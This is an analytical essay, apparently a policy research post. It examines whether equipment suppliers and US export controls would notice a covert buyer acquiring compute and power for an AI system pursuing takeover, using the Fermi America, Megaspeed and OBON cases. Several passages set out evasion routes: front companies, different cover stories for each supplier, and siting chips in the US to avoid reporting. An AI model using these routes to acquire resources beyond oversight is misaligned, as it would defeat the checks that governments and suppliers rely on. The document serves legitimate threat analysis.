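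Scarcity also pushes buyers to pay before their plans are complete. The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell says power companies now often place deposits before they have permits, or have even fully defined the project. Ten years ago a turbine salesperson might have found it strange to take a large deposit for a power plant with no location, but Strazik now describes this to investors as a normal part of the business.

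Sellers have become pickier about whether a project will be built, but they don't seem to have become more curious about what it is ultimately for, judging by what they tell investors and journalists. This distinction makes the executives' statements compatible. Their public remarks may leave out private doubts about particular customers. But a company that refused sales because it distrusted a buyer's purpose would have little reason to hide the policy, and none of these executives mentions one.

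A competent covert buyer might even look better than the average buyer. The electric utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts of new demand in mid-2024, and 68 percent of that came from projects that didn't control any land, according to SemiAnalysis. Developers often send speculative requests to several utilities to see which can connect them first. The imaginary company already has a plot of land, unlike the projects behind most of that demand.

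### Newcomers with very large orders

Fermi America shows how quickly a new company can acquire turbines. Rick Perry, a former US energy secretary, and Toby Neugebauer founded it in 2025, as Davis Polk's *Fermi $165 million equipment financing facility* notes. It plans an 11-gigawatt campus for AI data centers near Amarillo, Texas, on about 5,800 acres that it leases from Texas Tech University. Within its first year it had arranged to get turbines in four different ways:

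- It agreed to buy six unused Siemens Energy turbines, still in their crates, from a company called Firebird LNG. Fermi America pointed out that this equipment avoided the makers' multi-year waiting lists.
- It bought three second-hand General Electric gas turbines that had run at an industrial site in New Jersey, according to Industrial Info.
- It leased seven mobile GE turbines, with a total capacity of 157.5 megawatts, from Mobile Power Solutions, according to Modern Power Systems.
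- It signed letters of intent with Siemens Energy that included 1.1 gigawatts of larger turbines, as Cook (2025), in *Fermi America Orders Siemens Energy Turbine Tech to Power AI Campus*, reported.

Only the last of these looks like the order people imagine when they say a turbine maker would notice a new buyer. Siemens Energy did take part in the Firebird sale, perhaps because a buyer of unused turbines still wants the maker's help to get them running. But the maker's records may list a leased turbine under the leasing company's name, and a second-hand one under its first buyer's name. This kind of supply isn't unusual. Britt Burt, a researcher at Industrial Info, says developers with stalled projects may have turbines sitting in warehouses, and he doesn't expect the developers to have trouble selling them.

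A company that buys turbines from someone other than the maker can also skip the maker's questions about readiness. In December 2025, an unnamed company expected to be the first tenant of Fermi's campus pulled out of a $150 million funding agreement. Fermi's six Siemens turbines arrived in Texas in February 2026. Fermi did not announce an agreement with a contractor to build the rest of the plant around them until 30 June, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

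None of this suggests that Fermi was hiding anything. It issued a press release about nearly every turbine and sold shares to the public, and one of its founders had run for president. The company was new, but people in the industry knew who was behind it. Suppliers probably rely a good deal on knowing the founders when they decide whether to trust a new company. The AI in Karnofsky's scenario could benefit from this if one of its human allies were well known.

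Engine No. 1, an investment firm best known for winning seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021, was in an even better position to buy early. According to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), the firm spent three years securing about 4 gigawatts of gas turbines, along with transformers and other high-voltage equipment, before Chevron became its partner. Its power business, Joulent, now plans to supply a Microsoft data center in west Texas. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, 4 gigawatts would be enough for about 2 million chips. For a time, a financial firm with no customer for the electricity held enough generating equipment for fifty sites like the imaginary company's, and the purchase turned out to be a clever investment.

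Some large buyers of accelerators are also new. Nscale, a British neocloud, grew out of a cryptocurrency-mining business in 2024. In October 2025 it agreed to provide Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at sites in Europe and the United States, five times as many as the imaginary company wants. Nvidia had invested in Nscale and knew it well, and could see from the Microsoft contract where the money would come from. A newcomer without such an investor or customer would have to explain much more, unless it could pay in advance.

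### Project companies and code names

Even old companies often buy under unfamiliar names. Developers usually set up a separate company for each project to own the land, sign the contracts and borrow the money. If the project fails, its lenders can take its assets but usually can't pursue the parent company for the rest of the debt. A project that already sits in its own company is also easier to sell. Fermi borrowed $165 million for its six Siemens turbines through a subsidiary called Fermi Turbine Warehouse II LLC, though in this case the name identifies the parent.

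Other companies are harder to identify. Google applied for tax breaks on a data center in Midlothian, Texas, as Sharka LLC. Meta used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC for its very large data center in Louisiana. Because the local utility, Entergy, is building the gas plants that will supply the power, the turbine order need not name Laidley or Meta.

Developers have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. Landowners raise their prices if they learn that Google is buying, and rivals would like to know where it plans to expand. Some developers also want to settle the land purchase and the tax deal before any local residents start to object. Developers therefore give projects code names and ask officials, utilities and suppliers to sign confidentiality agreements.

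A supplier can often find out who owns a project company if it wants to. A new company has no credit history, so the supplier may ask the parent to guarantee payment. The parent then has to identify itself, which is a real obstacle for a front company. But the supplier is again asking for financial reasons, and a large enough deposit can replace the guarantee.

Confidentiality agreements normally let a supplier disclose what the law requires, but they may stop it from casually asking another supplier about a shared customer. Suppose the imaginary company tells the turbine maker that it is building a factory and the server maker that it is building a data center. Each story is plausible, and neither supplier is likely to hear what the other was told.

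In data-center development, a new company with a name that reveals little, a code-named site and a lawyer who insists on secrecy could easily be Google, though such a company would look suspicious in most other industries.

### How many flags would be right?

Some covert buyers would presumably still look odder than honest ones. Whether that is enough to expose them depends heavily on how many honest newcomers there are. Nobody publishes real figures, so the following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

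Suppose that 200 unfamiliar companies place large orders in a year, and one of them is covert. Suppliers apply a check that flags 80 percent of covert buyers and 10 percent of innocent ones. On average it flags 0.8 covert buyers and 19.9 innocent ones, or about 21 in total. Although the check is fairly good, only about 4 percent of its flags are right, because innocent buyers outnumber covert ones 199 to 1.

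Now the suppliers apply a second check to the companies that the first one flagged. It flags 80 percent of covert buyers and 5 percent of innocent ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. This leaves 0.64 covert buyers and about one innocent buyer, so 39 percent of the companies still flagged are covert buyers. A third check as good as the second would raise that to 91 percent.

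| What suppliers flag | Covert buyers flagged per year | Innocent buyers flagged per year | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unfamiliar large buyer | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Buyers that fail the first check | 0.8 | 19.9 | 4% |
| Buyers that fail both checks | 0.64 | 1.0 | 39% |
| Buyers that fail all three checks | 0.51 | 0.05 | 91% |

A check helps only to the extent that it flags covert buyers more often than innocent ones. Before any check, the odds that a given buyer is covert are 1 to 199. The first check is eight times as likely to flag a covert buyer as an innocent one (80 percent against 10 percent), so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 199. The second is sixteen times as likely, so a second flag raises the odds to 128 to 199, or a 39 percent chance that the buyer is covert.

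Flagging only the buyers that fail all three checks makes the flags much more reliable, but it lets nearly half of the covert buyers through.

Assuming one covert buyer a year probably overestimates how common they are. If there were one every ten years, only about 6 percent of the flags would be right after two checks. It may also be too optimistic to assume that the checks are independent. If both rely on the same documents, an honest company with messy paperwork will tend to fail both. If the second check flagged half of the innocent companies that failed the first, instead of 5 percent, the share of correct flags would again fall to about 6 percent, even with one covert buyer a year.

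Even if only about 4 percent of flags are correct, they could still be useful to a government office with a few investigators. It could look into 21 companies a year, and most would clear themselves quickly by showing that they have a tenant or a well-known parent. But a supplier that refused all 21 orders would lose about 20 genuine customers, each worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, for an 80 percent chance of stopping one covert buyer. A supplier would more likely ask a few questions and then ship.

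Assuming that covert buyers fail 80 percent of the time is also generous if suppliers rely on their existing commercial checks. Suppose suppliers check whether a buyer controls a site, and 68 percent of innocent newcomers fail, a figure borrowed from AEP Ohio. A careful covert buyer might fail only 10 percent of the time. The check would then flag about 135 innocent companies a year and probably miss the covert one. Failing it would be a sign of innocence, because a disorganised start-up is more likely to lack a site than a patient, well-funded buyer.

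The table's first row shows that flagging buyers only because they are unfamiliar would be right once in 200 times. That may justify a second look at a new customer if someone has a better check to apply next. This flag would also miss a covert buyer that took over a company with a long record of buying turbines or servers.

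## What do export controls make suppliers find out?

A seller can usually ignore its doubts about a customer. But US law requires exporters of advanced chips to find out certain things about the buyer, and to stop the sale or go to the government if they can't. Ordinary commerce has no such duty, and no agency that wants the answers. But the questions are about where the goods are going, who owns the customer and whether the use is forbidden, and the imaginary company with its 40,000 accelerators could probably answer all of them truthfully.

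### When a seller needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These rules apply to American goods and to many foreign goods made with American technology. An advanced chip made in Taiwan remains subject to them even after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

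Whether the seller needs a licence depends on what it is selling, where the goods are going, who will receive them and how they will be used. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods that includes the H100 and its successors. Since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send such chips to China. A year later BIS extended the requirement to other countries, including those under a US arms embargo. There are 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

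A supplier also needs a licence to supply servers to a firm headquartered in China, even when the servers are going to another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this.

BIS can choose to grant a licence, and its policy changes with politics. In January 2026, it stopped denying licences by default for sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China, and agreed to review applications case by case if applicants met certain conditions (BIS, 2026).

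A seller also has to check the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They need only a majority to add a name but must be unanimous to remove one, according to BIS. Exporters typically use software to compare their customers' names and addresses with the list.

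This works against a known offender that uses its own name, but a front company founded last month won't be on the list. BIS tried to narrow the gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The suspension is part of a trade truce in which China paused restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm thinks sellers still have a duty to look into ownership.

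Neither the list nor the ownership rule would affect one of the human allies Karnofsky describes if the government had never noticed them. BIS could probably list the ally's company once somebody identified it. The law lets BIS list foreign persons that the government considers a threat to national security, and a foreign company working for a rogue AI would surely qualify.

### What counts as knowledge

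Many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of some fact, such as that the chips will end up in China. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the fact is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, so a salesperson gains no protection by asking a customer not to mention the final destination.

BIS's long-standing guidance is that exporters generally don't have to verify what a customer tells them if nothing looks wrong. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to investigate the circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, as BIS (2025) explained in a rule for chip foundries. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the exporter should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

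Several red flags on BIS's standard list would fit the imaginary company. They include a customer that has little or no business background, offers to pay cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance, or declines routine installation, training or maintenance. Paying in advance and never asking for repairs would help a covert buyer avoid questions that suppliers ask for commercial reasons, but either might give an exporter a legal reason to ask questions.

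Suppose the company wants to put its accelerators in Norway and the seller notices these signs. The seller asks who owns the company, where the accelerators will go and what they are for. The company provides the owner's passport, the deeds to the land, an electricity contract and a plan to develop AI models for drug companies. The seller finds no link to China, a listed party or a military project, so it records the answers and ships the accelerators.

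The seller has done what the law requires, even if an AI system makes all the owner's decisions. No red flag would have prompted the seller to ask how he runs his company.

### Chip foundries and unknown designers

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, work under a stricter rule. BIS issued it in January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a little-known designer, were found in a Huawei processor.

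Until then a foundry mostly had to judge a chip by the designer's description and by a red flag for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that the flag was too easy to avoid. Some chips with fewer transistors were still powerful enough to need a licence. A designer could also order a chip just under the limit and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know what it was making, because its contract could forbid it from analysing the design file.

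The 2025 rule puts the burden on the designer. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is a controlled data-center chip, and it needs a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world. BIS chose the manufacturing process as the test partly because a foundry always knows which process it is using. There are three main ways out of the presumption:

- **An approved designer.** The designer applies to BIS, and the committee that runs the Entity List agrees to approve it.
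- **An authorised designer.** The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. As BIS first wrote the rule, this status became temporary in April 2026. A designer had to apply for approval to keep it, and then lost it 180 days after applying.
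- **A transistor count.** The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The limit started at 30 billion.

In November 2026 BIS made the third way harder to use. Designers from China and several other countries can no longer rely on it and now generally have to be approved or authorised.

This rule is the closest current law comes to the order-book idea. A designer that nobody has vetted starts under suspicion, the foundry can't clear it by accepting its word, and details of some orders go to the government. The drawback is that designers from countries outside the favoured group, such as Israel, can't become authorised at all, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't already approved.

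The imaginary company would not encounter any of this because it wants to buy finished accelerators. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC can make its chips without knowing who the final customer is. The rule would matter only if an AI system designed its own chips and looked for a foundry to make them.

### Data centers and their customers

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. BIS tried to stop this with an interim final rule. The rule came out in mid-November 2026 and took effect on 19 November, though it is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

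Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The total covers all the chips that those companies can use. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

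1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

It therefore takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, to exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for Nvidia's newer B200 and gets 334 chips, or five of the racks that Nvidia sells with 72 chips each. At $34,000 per chip, 334 B200s cost about $11 million, which is far too small an order to stand out in Nvidia's sales.

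Forty thousand H100s come to 633 million TPP, more than 50 times the limit, but the limit counts only the computing power that goes to companies from the restricted countries. A site with a million chips and no such customers stays under it, and so would the imaginary company.

More importantly, the rule now expects an exporter to obtain information about the checks that the data center makes on its own customers. These checks have to cover whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A data center "declining or being unable to provide information" is a red flag. Unless the exporter can resolve the flag before it ships the chips, it is presumed to know that they are going to a forbidden use.

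DataSection ordered 4,696 B200s for the site near Bangkok. If the server maker sold them under the new rule, it would have to ask how DataSection checks its customers and who owns them. The order comes to 169 million TPP, so even a tenth of it would put a Chinese customer over the limit.

The rule also counts sites that pool their computing power over a network as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Chips already in place can come under the rule if the data center later takes on restricted customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. Sellers now have to warn buyers about this. Data centers that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as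 those that suggest products to shoppers, if the operator files a report.

BIS also considers who benefits from the computing. Holland & Knight note that a customer from an unrestricted country can fall under the rules if it is training AI models for a Chinese company. The seller may therefore have to consider whom a customer is working for as well as who owns it. Someone looking for an AI-directed buyer would need to know something close to this. However, the party behind the customer has to be a company headquartered in a particular country, and an AI system is not a company and has no headquarters. A data center that runs only its owner's work also has no outside customers to check, and presumably the owner can just say so.

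The rule may not last in its current form. BIS used to advise that the regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It then supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. BIS now says a 2023 control already covered some of this renting, including cases where a restricted company used more than half of a data center's computing power. Anyone challenging the rule in court could quote BIS's earlier advice.

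### Five countries and one exemption

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties. For the five countries, BIS decides case by case, considering how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates.

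The seller doesn't need this licence if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the seller must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

These reports would give BIS a partial copy of the sellers' order books, which it could search for a buyer that had split its purchases among several sellers. But they cover only recipients the government has chosen to trust, and they can reach BIS after the chips have left. A seller that applies for a licence, by contrast, has to wait for an answer before shipping.

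The rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier. One exception would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Because that limit applied to the year's total, a buyer couldn't have avoided it by ordering a few hundred chips every month. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the scheme, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

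What a seller has to do for the imaginary company now depends on where the company puts its chips and who owns it.

| Site and owner | Does the seller need a licence? | What the seller must find out or report |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, American owner | No | Nothing, unless it has reason to think the chips will leave the country |
| Norway, Norwegian owner | No | How the data center checks its customers and their owners |
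| Norway, Chinese parent | Yes | The same, plus the details for a licence application |
| Malaysia, Malaysian owner | Yes | The same, plus the details for a licence application |
| Malaysia, American parent | No | The same, plus a monthly report naming the parties and their parents |

A covert buyer free to build anywhere would choose the United States, because the data-center control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data center hasn't been exported. The new control also doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from such a data center. An American seller can send 40,000 accelerators to an American company at a site in the United States without telling BIS anything.

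This gap is large because the United States has more AI data centers than any other country. It exists because the law is meant to keep chips away from foreign rivals. A smuggler supplying China eventually has to get the chips or the computing power out of the country, but an AI system whose only goal is to run more copies of itself doesn't.

### EUV machines, turbines and transformers

ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government to send an EUV machine to a customer in Taiwan or South Korea, because the European Union's list of goods with both civil and military uses includes lithography machines that work with light of very short wavelengths. The government let a licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

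American law backs up the Dutch licence. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip of US origin, and told sellers to presume that every tool contains one. The rule covers nearly all the world's chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, which has its own controls.

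An unknown buyer of an EUV machine would therefore have to satisfy a government as well as ASML. The licence requirement has the same kind of gap as the American rules, though, since ASML doesn't need a licence to supply a factory inside the EU, such as Intel's in Ireland. The gap matters less here because ASML's engineers would be in the building for months.

Sales of turbines and transformers face much lighter screening. Sellers don't generally need a licence to export ordinary power-station turbines or grid transformers to most countries. American rules control the know-how for making advanced turbine parts, which also go into jet engines, more strictly than the finished power-station turbines. Sanctions block sales to some countries, including Russia. Any seller under US jurisdiction still has to check the Entity List and watch for forbidden uses such as nuclear weapons.

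Ownership can matter for these sales too. In Legal 500's *[TIPS] 90 Days Until 2027* (2026), the trade lawyer Josh Rodman describes a client that wanted to sell about $250,000 of electrical power equipment to a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Jamaica. The subsidiary's Jamaican address and status as a separate company did not settle whether the sale was legal. The sale was worth far less than a large turbine costs, so export lawyers evidently do look at modest sales of power equipment.

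However, they are looking for sanctioned owners and destinations. No rule requires a turbine maker to presume the worst about an unknown buyer or find out who will use the electricity. If the imaginary company bought three 50-megawatt turbines for its site in Norway, the exporter would check some names against lists and ship the turbines. For a site in Texas, an American maker wouldn't need to consider export law unless it had reason to think the turbines would go abroad.

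### Who checks the answers

Customers can lie even to careful sellers, so BIS sometimes checks in person. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the proposed recipient before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment check, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be and the declared user is using them for the declared purpose.

A post-shipment check is good at catching diversion, because the inspector can see if the chips are missing. It would be much less useful against an AI-directed buyer that kept its chips where it said it would, because the inspector would find 40,000 accelerators running in a building that belonged to the right company.

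BIS can't visit many sites. In the 2023 fiscal year it completed roughly 1,500 checks worldwide, covering every kind of controlled good. It had eleven export control officers posted abroad, and travelling agents and embassy staff carried out some of the checks. The whole agency had fewer than 600 employees. As recently as 2025, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a territory that includes four of the five countries that now need licences. Congress has since given BIS more money, so the current numbers may be higher, but the November rule has also given it more to do.

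It isn't clear how enthusiastic BIS is about the new work. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026), and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Sellers have to do most of the checking, and BIS relies on large fines to make them careful. In February 2026, BIS announced that the American toolmaker Applied Materials had agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of a sale, or about $2.8 billion for the imaginary company's accelerators. Nvidia or a server maker therefore has a strong reason to find out whether a foreign customer has a Chinese parent, but not whether an AI system makes the customer's decisions, because failing to ask about that breaks no rule.

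## What happened when little-known companies bought AI chips worth billions?

In the past few years, several companies little known in the industry have bought huge quantities of AI chips. US officials suspect them of buying for customers in China, so their suppliers had a legal reason to be careful. If order books are good at exposing hidden buyers, they should have exposed these.

### Megaspeed

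Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors. In 2023 7Road split the business off in Singapore and renamed it. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried by ABS News Service, used trade records to trace its purchases. Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024, and Nvidia's chips started arriving that summer. The company, then about a year old, bought $1 billion of equipment in three months and roughly another billion in the next nine. Together these purchases equal nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales for a year.

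Megaspeed kept importing chips, and by November 2025 it had brought in at least 136,000, more than three times as many as the imaginary company wants. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

The Times' reporters looking into Megaspeed found a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur, and couldn't establish where the billions came from. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags", including the company's claims about its ownership. Nvidia officials said they had seen none. Nvidia's compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it was wholly owned by a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

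Megaspeed bought most of its early chips from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. Nvidia's order book could therefore have listed an American company as the buyer of chips that were going to Megaspeed.

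Some of the money may have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes company records that Reuters reported on. The records include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for another 440, both from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Each works out to about $3.45 million per system, which would fit the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If so, the second order was for about 32,000 chips.

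Apex was renting computers in overseas data centers, and the records don't show any hardware going to China. US rules generally allowed this kind of renting at the time, and Alibaba denies any illegal diversion. But even if everything was legal, the paying customer was several companies away from Nvidia. A chip could pass through Aivres, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed before Apex rented it.

### Who noticed Megaspeed, and when

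The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity, according to the official account summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 the department, which didn't have Nvidia's order book, asked the company for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it had seen nothing suspicious.

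In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singapore police inspected one of Megaspeed's sites the same month and interviewed its chief executive. VOA says sales ended in August 2025, but Nvidia says June, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

Most of the chips had already shipped. MEXC reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement was due to start. A supplier could easily have seen this rush in its orders, but honest customers had the same reason to hurry.

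The supply did not stop completely, either. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. MEXC mentions that a batch of Blackwell chips arrived in November 2025. This fits his claim, but Nvidia's partners may have been filling older orders.

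Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly, which is more than most suppliers would do, but the visits didn't settle where the chips were. It catalogued equipment there equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That left about 50,000 of the imported chips unaccounted for. Nvidia said it had also checked warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference. In mid-December 2025, it said it had identified "substantially" all the products.

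Journalists found the gap by comparing Nvidia's count with Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia could have made a similar comparison using its own sales and those of its partners, and perhaps it did.

Searches in 2026 produced more evidence, some of it weak. At the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips, according to an unnamed official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official said investigators believe much of the hardware went on to China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American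 law firm to inventory its chips. When the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in November 2026, they announced no charges against the company.

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban, the US government added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department's delay, but he also asked, "Did Nvidia know their client?", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia did know Megaspeed in the ordinary sense, since it had met the company's executives, checked its owners and walked around its data centers.

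A week later, a supplier's records did help trace a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used the rack's serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had delivered it in late 2025, with export permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. Financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte has not named the customer but says it will stop supplying it if it confirms a breach. Like the shipping documents for Syria's barite, Gigabyte's records helped to reconstruct a sale after the goods had arrived.

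### Supermicro and OBON

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people in a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The prosecutors allege that the buyer, a South-east Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1, passed most of the servers on to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describes the firm as a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies it as OBON, of Bangkok.

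Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors say the purchases began in 2024. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the total went there.

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of the three defendants, co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and worked in business development. He has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to help prosecutors. The third defendant, a former general manager of Supermicro's Taiwanese business, remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

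If the charges are true, this case weakens the order-book idea more than Megaspeed's does. The idea depends on a supplier's staff wanting to know who the buyer is, but a director of this supplier allegedly knew and helped hide the buyer's identity.

Supermicro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 of the servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). But prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China and that members of the group deceived the inspectors. They also allege that Sun and others prepared a similar deception for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Epoch AI notes that BIS, the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public.

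### Should Nvidia have noticed that OBON had no room?

US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the roughly 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers needed. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running, so a new one of that size would have been news.

The figure is about right. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the rate for an H100 server before cooling, 80,000 chips need 104 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they need 160 megawatts.

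Nvidia disagrees that this should have worried anyone. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia argues that a young company can borrow against its servers and use the money to pay for things like data-center space. A company might therefore reasonably buy servers before it has a building for them.

This argument has some merit. Fermi America had its turbines in Texas months before it announced a contractor to build the plant, and Engine No. 1 spent years collecting turbines without a customer for the electricity. Treating every such buyer as a suspect would mostly flag entrepreneurs.

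But chips lose value much faster in storage than turbines do, and Nvidia's chief executive had seen no point in allocating them to data centers that weren't ready. A growth plan could explain why a startup bought its first few thousand chips before its building was ready. It is a much weaker explanation for 80,000, because by then a seller could ask what had happened to the earlier ones.

The better defence for Nvidia is that OBON was Supermicro's customer, so Nvidia may have seen only that Supermicro was buying a lot of chips, as it always does. Supermicro had the delivery records and could have asked for the address of the building, but the alleged conspirators worked at Supermicro.

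The law gave neither company much reason to investigate. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS can fine a company that didn't know about a violation but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that chip companies therefore do the minimum needed to avoid legal trouble and often don't know where their products end up.

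Nvidia has since changed how it oversees exports. In November 2026 it said it had formed a committee on trade compliance and national-security risks, and on 30 November it announced a new compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. A committee of independent directors has also hired outside lawyers to investigate possible foreign targeting, Observer reports. These changes affect who is responsible inside Nvidia, and the company may still not tell outsiders who its customers are. Also on 30 November, Malaysia's trade minister publicly urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records with his government.

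### Sophgo and the chip inside Huawei's processor

TSMC could recognise a disguised customer more easily than any server maker could, because a foundry has the design of every chip it makes. It had also made an early Ascend AI processor for Huawei, before American rules ended that business in 2020. Yet it then made chips for Sophgo that matched one in a later Ascend processor.

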